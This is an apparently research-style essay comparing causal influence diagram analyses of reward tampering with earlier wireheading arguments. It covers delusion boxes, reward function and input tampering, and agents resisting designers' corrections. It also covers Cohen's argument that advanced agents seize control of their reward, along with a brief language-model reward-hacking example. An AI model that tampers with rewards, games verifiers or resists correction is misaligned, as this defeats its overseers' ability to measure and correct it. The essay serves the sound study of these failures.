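# Did causal-incentive analyses predict anything beyond older wireheading arguments?

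## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Its designers choose a reward that they hope will measure how well it does some task. A capable agent may instead find a way to interfere with the process that produces the reward, increasing the reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward tampering. Wireheading is an older and looser word for much the same thing.

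Two bodies of work contain arguments that reward maximisers may behave like this. The older arguments run up to about 2017 and consist of verbal reasoning and mathematics about idealised agents. The causal-incentive analyses began around 2018. They represent the agent's situation as a graph of causes and effects, called a causal influence diagram, and use it to work out what the agent has reason to influence. Critics replied that this mostly restated what people in the field already knew. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), the central paper, half concedes the point. It says that most of its remedies had appeared in earlier work and that its own contribution was to state the assumptions under which each remedy works. What did the diagrams add, and do any experiments since then support them, or only the older arguments?

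### Observed and intended reward

Reinforcement learning usually starts with a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state comes with a reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the whole run. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

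This framework assumes that someone can assign rewards to states so that maximising them accomplishes the task. Everitt and colleagues doubt this, and they distinguish two kinds of reward. The observed reward, R(Sₜ; Θₜ), is what the agent receives at step t, where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ represents the reward function in force at that step, typically a program running on a computer. The intended reward, R(Sₜ; Θ′), is what the agent would receive if the reward tracked the task its designers want done, where Θ′ is the reward function they have in mind. Θₜ has a time index because the program can change during the run, while Θ′ is fixed.

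In one version of the grid, two parameters set the values of a diamond and a rock. Each is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip them by standing on certain tiles. The intended values are +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. If the agent sets both to +1 and pushes one diamond and two rocks into the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 at every step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. An agent that keeps the intended values and brings in only the diamond has an observed and an intended reward of 1. Anyone who looked only at observed reward would rate the first agent three times as good.

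The gap is a current problem for language models too. Developers often train them with a verifier, which checks only whether the model reaches the right answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that a verifier can't distinguish an honest answer from one taken from a hacked answer key. Both therefore earn the same observed reward, although the developers wanted only the honest one.

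### Four ways to be paid without doing the work

Suppose that parents pay a child for good marks at school. A list on the fridge shows how much each mark earns, and the parents pay when the report card comes home.

The child could take the money straight from the parents' purse. This is wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its reward signal instead of earning reward by doing the task. Altering the list on the fridge would be reward function tampering, which means changing the implemented reward function or the feedback that trains it. Sulking until the parents raise their prices would be tampering with the feedback. A child who changes a C to an A on the report card commits input tampering, which means feeding the reward function false information about the world. A child who signs up for the easiest courses has done none of these things, and the problem in that case is that the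 parents wrote a bad list.

Cases involving machines follow the same pattern. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a capable agent could use it to maximise the score directly, which would be reward function tampering. Their example of input tampering is a self-driving car that discovers a fault in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. The extreme case is the delusion box, an imagined device that gives an agent control over everything its reward function receives. The standard example of a badly written reward is a boat race described by OpenAI, in which the agent could score well without finishing the course. Anthropic makes the same distinction, classing a model's praise for a poem it knows to be bad as specification gaming, and a model's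 rewriting of a reward in its own training to always return 100 as tampering.

Wireheading has the least settled meaning of these terms. Everitt and colleagues use it for tampering with the reward program or its output, which they count as one form of reward function tampering, but they note that other writers have used it for related problems.

The line between tampering and exploiting a loophole is also less clear than the examples suggest. Everitt and colleagues exclude "gaming" from reward tampering, but then describe input tampering as a variety of gaming, since the agent feeds misleading information to a reward function that it leaves intact. The car differs from the boat because it exploits a broken link between the facts and the information its reward function receives. Whether that link counts as broken depends on what the designers had in mind. A robot may acceptably change what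 its camera records by turning its head, but taping a picture over the lens goes outside the range of variation that its designers allowed for. Reward function tampering also depends on what the designers had in mind because, as Everitt and colleagues define it, the agent must break some condition that the designers were relying on.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a plain-language post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, uses a grid modelled on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players push words around to change the rules. Changing the rules is how the original game is meant to be played, but in the grid it counts as tampering, because the user wanted diamonds and the agent has changed the rules to reward rocks. Similarly, a model that copies the answer key leaves the verifier unchanged, so on these definitions it has exploited a weak check, whereas a model that rewrites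 the key has tampered with the reward function. An experimenter therefore has to define in advance what counts as tampering, or the result will be open to dispute.

### A small causal influence diagram

The diagrams combine two older tools: the influence diagram, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson described in 1984 for analyzing decisions, and the causal graph, as formulated by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces them with the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is a decision node, which represents something the agent chooses. The person's fitness is a utility node, which represents what the agent tries to maximize. Chance nodes represent everything else, which here means how active the person is and the step count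 on a fitness tracker.

Solid arrows represent causal influence. They run from activity to both the step count and fitness, and from the recommendation to fitness. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it chooses. An information link runs to the recommendation from the step count but not from activity, because the program cannot measure activity directly.

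A diagram of reward tampering needs only four nodes. The agent's action is a decision node, the resulting state and the reward function then in force are chance nodes, and the reward is a utility node. One path of arrows runs from the action to the state to the reward. In the grid, this path represents the agent pushing a diamond into the goal area and being rewarded for it. A second path runs from the action to the reward function to the reward, and represents the agent stepping on a tile that changes the reward for a rock. The textbook version of the problem has no arrow from the action to the reward function, and most textbook diagrams would have no node for the reward function. Leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct influence, so anyone drawing the diagram has to decide whether the agent can influence its own reward function.

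The graph has no loops and shows only which nodes may influence which others. Calculating expected utility also requires a probability distribution for each chance and utility node, given the nodes with arrows into it. The agent chooses the distribution at the decision node, called its policy, to maximize the expected sum of the utility nodes. One can determine the agent's incentives by applying a rule about the paths through the graph.

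### From the rats of 1954 to the diagrams of 2021

The term "wireheading" comes from experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that electric current works as a reward when delivered to certain parts of a rat's brain. *James Olds*, a memoir by Thompson (1999), reprints Olds's own description of the experiments. The experimenters starved a rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and an electric stimulus halfway down one of them. The rat learned to go to the stimulus, stopped there, and never reached the food. Another rat, given a lever that switched on the current, stimulated itself about once every five seconds.

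Everitt and colleagues retell this as rats "forgetting to eat and sleep". The part about eating is accurate, and the review *Dopamine and Beyond* also reports that rats pursue such stimulation in preference to food and water. Olds's account gives less support to the part about sleep, because the first rat wandered off after several shocks and fell asleep, and the rat at the lever dozed off soon after the experimenter cut the current. A bigger difference from the machine case is that the experimenters put in the electrode and wired up the lever. The rats show that an animal will use a shortcut to reward when given one, but they don't show that it would find a way into its own reward system.

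The argument about machines came half a century later. According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward function tampering, in 2007 work on agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would try to preserve their reward functions. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the delusion box in 2011, and Bill Hibbard proposed a way to avoid the problem in 2012. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, with various co-authors, published papers on self-modification in 2016 and on corrupted reward signals in 2017.

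In June 2018, Everitt and Hutter used causal graphs to analyse wireheading, delusion boxes and related failures in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. Causal influence diagrams arrived in February 2019 with the paper that contains the calorie example. The reward tampering paper followed in August and was still being revised in March 2021. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues found that the 2019 definition of an incentive included events that the agent has no feasible way to bring about, and so overstated what shapes the agent's behaviour. The repaired framework appears in *Agent Incentives* (2021), where Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues prove which graphs admit each of four kinds of incentive. Two of these were already in the literature and two were new. Because the definition changed, it matters which year's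 version a supposed prediction relies on.

The two bodies of work should be separated by method, according to whether an argument uses causal diagrams. People and topics can't separate them, because Everitt, Hutter, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg all wrote on both sides, and the later papers deliberately take up the same problems. If the diagrams contributed something, arguments that use them should differ from arguments that don't. The overlap in authors helps this comparison, since it makes a difference less likely to come from different people having different hunches.

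The 2018 report is hard to classify. Its causal graphs lack the special decision and utility nodes of an influence diagram. The agent's policy is an ordinary node, and a separate equation states what the agent maximises. But the report's front page carries a notice that the 2019 paper supersedes it. Counting it as a first draft of the causal-incentive analyses is generous to them, since its ideas then count as theirs rather than as borrowings from other work. The choice makes little difference for the best-known remedy, current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent judges imagined futures by the reward function it holds now. The 2018 report already contains this remedy under the name "simulation optimization", but the 2019 paper credits the idea to Schmidhuber, whose work belongs with the older arguments however the report is classified.

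### What a later theory can add

An old claim holds that a reward maximiser will tamper with its reward if it can. A later, better theory might contribute a new prediction, a more precise condition for tampering, or a clearer statement of the claim.

A prediction is new if it concerns behaviour that the older work denied or never considered. For example, a diagram might imply that two learning algorithms with the same reward and the same opportunity to interfere would treat that opportunity differently. If nobody had said so before, running both algorithms would test the diagram but not the older claim.

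A sharper condition keeps the old prediction but limits it to fewer cases. For example, Omohundro claimed that agents preserve their reward functions, and a proof that only agents that plan in a certain way do so would narrow that claim. The old and new claims would then make different predictions about agents that plan in other ways, and an experimenter could build such an agent to test them.

Stating an argument more clearly doesn't change what it predicts. For example, calling the delusion box "input tampering" and drawing it next to reward function tampering gives no reason to expect different behaviour. The clearer statement can still be useful, for instance if it helps a designer notice that fixing one problem leaves the other unsolved, but no experiment on agents could favour it over the older wording.

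We can tell these apart in practice by asking what an experimenter would see that the older arguments gave no reason to expect. A prediction is generic if it follows equally well from rival theories or common knowledge, and distinctive if it follows from one theory while its rivals contradict it or leave it open. Theories of confirmation differ on how much a successful generic prediction supports a theory.

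The 2019 paper "Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" mostly claims to give more precise conditions than earlier work. It criticises Hibbard for showing only in specific cases that his remedy for the delusion box works. It also criticises Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who defined safe interruptibility in 2016, for not spelling out what their definition implied for the agent's incentives. Neither criticism is that they predicted the wrong behaviour.

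## What the older wireheading arguments already claimed

Most of the older arguments describe what an agent of a certain design will do if given a certain opportunity, and they contradict each other if those conditions are left out. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would keep the parts of themselves that measure utility from being corrupted. Ring and Orseau (2011) argued in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that three of the four ideal agents they studied would falsify their own inputs. Both claims can be true because they concern agents whose utility depends on different things.

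### Agents that protect their goals

Omohundro expects a system that can improve itself to express its goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Suppose the system's goal is to win at chess, and it considers rewriting itself to collect stamps instead. It has to judge this plan by its current goal. A stamp collector would win fewer games, so the plan scores badly and the system rejects it.

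Omohundro called this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He expected such drives in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", although he discussed exceptional systems that would want to modify their utility functions. His argument is verbal, and it assumes that the system can foresee what the change would do and judges the result by its present goal.

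Jürgen Schmidhuber had already built this kind of judgement into the design of an agent, the Gödel machine, in 2007. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Some rewrites pass this test, such as faster code that chooses the same actions. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that the rule also covers the utility function, so the machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is useful by the standard of the current one.

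The Gödel machine's proof requirement protects whatever its present utility function measures. If that function measures the reward received, the machine can leave the function unchanged and still prefer a rigged reward, because the function assigns it a higher value. Ring and Orseau note in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using their delusion box.

### The delusion box

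Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and that fits its observations so far. It gives more weight to shorter programs and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it, but researchers can use it to study what an agent would do if it never overlooked a better option.

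Suspicions that AIXI would interfere with its own rewards predate the delusion box. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard credits AIXI's creator, Hutter, with discussing agents that corrupt the source of their rewards.

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts, a move in the world and a program for the box to run. The box runs the program on each observation from the world, and the agent receives the output. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The question is which agents would reprogram it.

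A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. It can therefore program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Whether this is worth trying depends on P, the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. Let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and the agent doesn't use it.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and, at worst, 0 when it doesn't. It therefore expects at least P. If it leaves the box alone, it gets r when the box exists and, at best, 1 when it doesn't, so it expects at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent is sure to use the box once the lowest value of using it exceeds the highest value of leaving it alone:

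P > Pr + (1 − P)

P(2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or 2/3. At P = 0.7, using the box is worth at least 0.7, and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. An agent that already averages 0.9 has less to gain, so its threshold is higher, at about 0.91.

Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. It may do so earlier, since both estimates lean towards leaving the box alone. Suppose that trying to use a box that doesn't exist doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so that in a world without one it averages r whatever it does. If it also averages r when it leaves the box alone in a world that has one, using the box is worth P + (1 − P)r and leaving it alone is worth r. With r below 1, using the box is then better for any P above zero.

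The calculation also assumes that the agent has found out about the box. Ring and Orseau stipulate that it has explored enough for P to be as high as the argument needs. Hibbard restates their two estimates and agrees that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1, but adds that their arguments aren't complete proofs. Ring and Orseau don't claim that they are, and call their results "statements" and "arguments".

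Their other three agents receive no reward. The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It uses the box when faking those observations is quicker than reaching the goal. If faking them takes 3 steps and reaching the goal takes 10, the agent is sure to use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷ (about 0.8 per cent).

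The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Once it assigns the box's existence a probability above 50%, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence, because it would sometimes predict observations from the real world incorrectly.

The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility from ruling out hypotheses about its environment. A box the agent has programmed itself gives it no information about the world on the other side, so the agent doesn't use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. The knowledge-seeking agent was the only one of their four agents that behaved as its designers intended, and they concluded that it may be the best design for a general AI.

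They then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the environment can replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. A reinforcement-learning agent that has fixed its reward at 1 gets full reward for exactly as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

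An agent of that kind may also never retry an action that once led the environment to delete the agent's code for a step, even if the action has since become harmless.

To cheat, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them to threats. The reinforcement-learning agent avoids this problem because it can overwrite its reward and still see everything else. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first find safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then switch on the box. This goes beyond predicting that an agent will cheat, because it also describes what the agent would do before and after.

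### Utility that depends on the world

Ring and Orseau's remedy was to build agents that seek knowledge. Hibbard objected that such agents have a very specialised utility function, and looked for a remedy that would suit agents with a variety of human purposes.

Dewey had addressed much the same problem in *Learning What to Value* (2011), where he argued that reinforcement-learning agents would alter their environments to get reward whether or not this achieved what their designers wanted. He also described observation-utility maximisers, which calculate utility themselves from their history of actions and observations instead of receiving a reward from outside. He proposed an agent that has a pool of possible utility functions and weights them according to what it observes.

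However, moving the utility calculation inside the agent isn't enough to prevent wireheading. Dewey acknowledged that observation-utility maximisers have no characteristic behaviour, because any agent can be described as one. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent calculates its own utility but still uses the delusion box, because its calculation depends only on what it observes.

Hibbard's agent instead learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. Because he cares about the dogs and not about the sight of them, he has reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about how they are.

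In the simpler of his two small examples, the environment contains a variable that can change only once every four steps, and the agent gets a utility of 1 each time it predicts the variable correctly. If the agent keeps watching, it gets three predictions in four right and has to guess the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. It can also switch on a delusion box, which lets it choose what it observes. But false observations don't change the variable, and without true ones the agent can only guess. That would lower its average to 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

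In the other example, the agent never observes the relevant variable and has to infer it from two others. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance of a random disturbance, so old estimates gradually become useless and the agent again does better if it keeps looking.

The same reasoning explains why Omohundro could reach the opposite conclusion from Ring and Orseau. An agent that values something in the world loses by corrupting its own measurements, because it then makes worse decisions about that thing, whereas an agent that values the measurements themselves gains. Hibbard says his result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's, since they considered utility functions that depend only on observations. The distinction soon became familiar enough that *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* deals with it in a footnote, which sets aside reinforcement-learning agents because they may wirehead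 and considers instead an AI whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs".

Hibbard's remedy has limits, most of which he mentions himself. The agent avoids the box only because it needs information. In a perfectly predictable environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer value observing, and would lose this reason for keeping the box off. Designers also have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, in terms the agent can later match to some part of that model.

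The agent's model also has to be accurate. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, a kind of failure he calls serious but much simpler than wireheading. As the 2019 reward tampering paper pointed out, he had shown only by example that his agents avoid the delusion box.

An agent that learns its utility from human values might also increase that utility by changing the humans. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes that the agent judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time, so that changing people's values wouldn't change how the agent rates the plan that changed them.

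### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent with a good utility function might still replace it with a bad one. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, a 2011 companion paper by Orseau and Ring, considers agents that can modify their own code, in an environment that can read the code but can't change it. By Ring and Orseau's summary, such an agent becomes mortal because it can modify its code so that it can no longer optimise its utility function.

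Hibbard proved that a self-modifying agent will keep its utility function if the environment can't read or change the agent's program and the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The agent already follows the best policy under its current utility function, so replacing that function can't raise its score as measured by that function. The proof doesn't depend on where the utility comes from, so it covers agents that value their observations as well as agents that value the world.

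Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether a utility maximiser reasons like this depends on how it evaluates the future. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. By submitting a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compare three ways the agent could evaluate this option.

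| Type of agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow later | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever it will have by then | Present or modified; the result is the same | Replaces its utility function |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one, even after a modification | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The one that the modification would install | Makes only harmless modifications |

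Each utility is at most 1, and the agent multiplies it by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10. Submitting the command guarantees the hedonistic agent this maximum, whatever happens on the chessboard.

The realistic agent applies its original utility function to the same future. It foresees a successor that would be satisfied with any move and would therefore win fewer games, so it keeps playing. This remedy later became known as current-reward-function optimisation. The ignorant agent also applies the right standard, but it wrongly assumes that it will go on choosing moves as before, so it sees no difference between submitting the command along with a good move and just making the move.

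Everitt, Filan and colleagues made Omohundro's claim more precise by specifying that an agent will preserve its goals if it can foresee the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. They also improved on Hibbard's proof, which showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. This also holds for ignorant agents, so it doesn't distinguish safe designs from unsafe ones. For realistic agents, they proved that every optimal policy makes only essentially harmless modifications.

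The result is narrower than it may seem, because it covers protection of the utility function but not of its inputs. According to a footnote, the realistic agent might still alter the chess program so that it reports a high reward when the agent isn't winning. The Gödel machine had the same limitation.

The protection also causes problems. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the agent is supposed to learn what people value, and its utility function changes as it learns, it will prefer to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

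The theorems apply to agents that already know what each self-modification would do, which leaves room for later work on learning. Everitt, Filan and colleagues also treat Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms for learning the value of actions from experience, as following a single policy throughout. The theorems give no reason to expect these two algorithms to respond differently to the same opportunity to interfere.

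### How much follows from the definition

Ring and Orseau write that the reinforcement-learning agent "trivially" uses the box. The report on AIXIjs, a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, calls wireheading rational "almost by definition". Both descriptions are fair for an ideal reward maximiser. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward will take an action that fixes its reward at the maximum, provided that such an action exists, the agent is confident that it would work, and no other action promises as much. No experiment could refute this inference, because if an agent declined the action, that would show only that one of these conditions was false in its case.

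Much the same is true of the reassuring results. Everitt, Filan and colleagues say it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well according to their original utility function, since that is what they maximise.

A real system may not fit the theorem's assumptions. A program trained with rewards might not choose its actions by predicting future reward, and one that does might never discover how to interfere with that reward. An experiment with a trained system can therefore be informative even if the theorem is trivial, but it mainly tests whether the theorem applies.

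Some of the older work also reached conclusions that few people would guess from the definition of a reward maximiser. One is that an agent in full control of its reward might behave as if it cared only about survival. Others are that an agent with a goal and no reward would also use the delusion box, and that an agent could calculate its own utility and still be vulnerable. These conclusions follow from assumptions about particular designs, and they imply differences that an experimenter could look for. Given the same box, an agent that values its observations should use it, while one that values the state of the world and needs to keep track of it should not. The idea that tampering depends on how an agent evaluates its options therefore predates the later theories.

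### The claims made by 2017

The literature by then also included Orseau and Armstrong's work on safe interruptibility and that of Everitt and his co-authors on corrupted reward signals. The works discussed above made these claims:

1. Schmidhuber (2007): an agent that must prove each rewrite useful by its present utility function will change that function only if the function itself favours the change.
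2. Omohundro (2008): almost all advanced goal-seeking systems will protect their utility functions and the systems that measure utility, unless someone counteracts the tendency.
3. Ring and Orseau (2011): if an agent seeks reward, correct predictions or a goal defined by its observations, and is confident enough that it can control its observations, it will falsify them. For the goal-seeking agent, this must also be the quicker route.
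4. Ring and Orseau (2011): an ideal knowledge-seeking agent with the same opportunity will not consistently falsify its observations.
5. Ring and Orseau (2011): a reward maximiser that controls its reward, but whose code the environment can overwrite, can behave exactly like an agent that seeks only to survive.
6. Orseau and Ring (2011): an agent that can rewrite its own code can destroy its ability to pursue its utility function.
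7. Dewey (2011): a reinforcement-learning agent will alter its environment to get reward even if this defeats its designers' purpose. Designers should instead build agents that learn which utility function to use.
8. Hibbard (2012): an agent that computes utility from a learned model of the world will avoid the delusion box, at least in two worked examples where it needs observations to keep track of what it values.
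9. Hibbard (2015): an agent that learns its utility from people may corrupt that source. Judging outcomes from the perspective of people at a different time can prevent this.
10. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016): an agent that judges the future by its future utility function will replace that function with one that is easier to satisfy.
11. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016): an agent that fails to anticipate the effects of self-modification may harm itself by accident.
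12. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016): an agent that anticipates those effects and judges them by its current utility function will make only harmless modifications. It will also resist correction by its designers, and it may still tamper with its inputs.

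## What a causal influence diagram can predict

The older arguments mostly depend on identifying an agent's best action, which requires knowing how much reward each action would bring. Researchers use causal influence diagrams for the narrower question of which variables the agent could have any reason to influence, and they can sometimes answer it without knowing any of the rewards.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

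Carey, Langlois and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. To analyse the decision, one first draws a node for each variable. The lecturer's choice is the decision node, and the students' test performance is the utility node. The chance nodes include attendance, student illness, and reviews of the lecturer's recent paper.

The arrows show that putting the lecture online affects attendance and also directly affects test performance. Attendance affects test performance, and illness affects attendance.

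The last step is to look for a directed path, a route that follows the arrows forwards, from the decision through the variable to the utility. Attendance is on such a path, so the lecturer may have a reason to influence it. Student illness is not on one, because no arrows lead to it from the decision, even though healthier students would do better on the test. The reviews aren't on one either, because moving the lecture online doesn't change them and they don't affect the test.

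The 2019 definition didn't require a path from the decision, so by that definition a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if the program couldn't.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives the repaired definition, which relies on an unusual hypothetical. The lecturer keeps the lecture offline, but attendance is what it would have been with the lecture online, and nothing else about the decision changes. If the expected test results would differ from those of an ordinary offline lecture, the lecturer's influence on attendance matters.

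In general, let U be the agent's total utility, o what the agent observes before deciding, and d some alternative decision. X_d is the value that the variable X would have taken under d. U(X_d) is the utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision kept its effects by every other route. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

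E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

The sign is "not equal", so an agent also has this incentive when changing X would cost it utility. Carey, Langlois and colleagues write that the agent either benefits from controlling X or would lose by giving up that control.

### What the graphical test proves

*Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one set of numbers fitting the diagram would produce it. A particular agent has the incentive only if the numbers in its own situation produce it. The theorem also applies to a task with many steps if one treats the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

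The test is sound, meaning that if no path runs from the decision through X to the utility, no numbers could produce an incentive. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision would not change X, and if no path leads from X to the utility, changing X would not change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal.

The test is also complete, which means that when there is a path, some numbers do produce an incentive. For example, each variable on the path could copy the one before it, with the utility depending on nothing else. An agent that chooses 1 then gets a utility of 1, but would get 0 if X took the value it would have had under a choice of 0. Any test that used only the graph and cleared more variables would therefore sometimes clear one that the agent had an incentive to influence.

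Soundness means that a missing path rules out an incentive, whatever the numbers in the model. Completeness means that a path shows only that some numbers would create one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the reward tampering paper that a diagram can establish that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that it is present. An arrow from X to Y means that Y may depend on X, but under the actual probabilities Y might not depend on X at all.

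The same paper begins by warning that reinforcement-learning agents will often have an instrumental goal to tamper, since tampering can increase observed reward. That warning can't come from the diagram, because it relies on a judgement about how much reward an agent gets by tampering. Ring and Orseau relied on the same judgement in 2011.

Everitt and colleagues use another rule that limits the reasons an agent can have for influencing something. If every path from a variable to the utility passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain from influencing that variable only by making it more informative. For example, a robot might wipe its camera lens because a clear picture helps it choose its next move. But this rule, too, only rules out other reasons, so it doesn't imply that the robot will wipe the lens.

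### Tampering that pays 10, 3 or nothing

The four-node diagram of reward tampering contains an action, a state, a reward function and a reward. Suppose the agent has time either to push six diamonds into the goal area, for a reward of 1 each, or to walk to a tile that rewrites the reward function. Tampering leaves the goal area empty, but the rewritten function gives a reward of 10 whatever the area contains. That exceeds the 6 from pushing the diamonds, so the agent should tamper.

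Now suppose the rewritten function gives a reward of only 3. The agent's best action is now to work instead, but the diagram has the same nodes and arrows as before, so nobody could have used it to predict which action the agent would choose.

More surprisingly, under the formal definition an agent can have an incentive on the reward function and never tamper with it. When tampering yields a reward of 10, the agent tampers, and it has the incentive because the original function would give its empty goal area 0. When tampering yields 3, the agent works instead and gets 6 for its six diamonds. The rewritten function would give those diamonds only 3, so the agent still has an incentive on the reward function, but now it has reason to leave the function alone.

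The first set of numbers also shows that a path can exist without an incentive. The diagram has a path from the action through the state to the reward, but an agent that has secured a fixed reward of 10 gains nothing from moving diamonds, so it has no incentive to influence the state.

To remove the incentive on the reward function, the designers have to cut the path through it, which they can do in two places. They can lock the program so the tile does nothing, which removes the arrow from the action to the reward function. Or they can leave the tile working and have the agent score its plans with a protected copy of the original function, which removes the arrow from the modifiable function to the agent's utility. Either way, tampering is worth 0 to the agent because it brings in no diamonds.

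| Design | Value of working | Value of tampering | Best action | Incentive on the reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten function pays 10 | 6 | 10 | Tamper | Yes, to rewrite it |
| Rewritten function pays 3 | 6 | 3 | Work | Yes, to leave it alone |
| Path removed | 6 | 0 | Work | None |

With the path removed, the agent has no reason to step on the tile, however large a reward the rewritten function would return.

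### What an experiment could confirm

A causal influence diagram with a path through the reward function is consistent both with an agent that tampers and with one that never does, so observing tampering can't confirm anything distinctive about the diagram. Tampering can count against a diagram that lacks the path, provided that the agent tampered for the sake of its utility.

A causal influence diagram's distinctive predictions come from its missing arrows. To test them, an experimenter could start with an agent that tampers, change the design to remove the path, and see whether the tampering stops. The two agents need equal ability and opportunity to tamper, and the redesigned one should still be good at collecting diamonds, since an agent too limited to find the tile would also leave its reward function alone.

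Where the experimenter cuts the path also matters. If the tile is locked, everyone would expect a competent agent to ignore it, even without a diagram. If the tile still works and would raise the observed reward to 10, anyone who thinks agents pursue observed reward would expect tampering, while the diagram shows no incentive to tamper. Raising that reward to 1,000 makes the test harder still. If an older argument made the same prediction about the same design, a success would support that argument too.

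*Agent Incentives* points out that all optimal policies might affect a variable in the same way even when the agent has no incentive to influence it. If the tile lies on the shortest route to a diamond, the agent that uses a protected copy will step on it and rewrite the function by accident. The diagram rules out only an incentive to rewrite the function, so a fair experiment would place the tile away from the route, or measure how far the agent goes out of its way to reach it.

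### An argument that tampering will happen

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from observations will have reason to take over the process that supplies its reward. A causal influence diagram can't support this kind of prediction, which requires assumptions about what the agent learns and how it acts.

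Michael Cohen explains the argument with an example in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent has no ready-made model of the world, so it has to work out where its reward comes from.

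Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. In the "distal" model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the "proximal" model, it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by writing a different number on a sheet of paper and placing it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. The agent's best plan is then to secure lasting control over what the camera sees.

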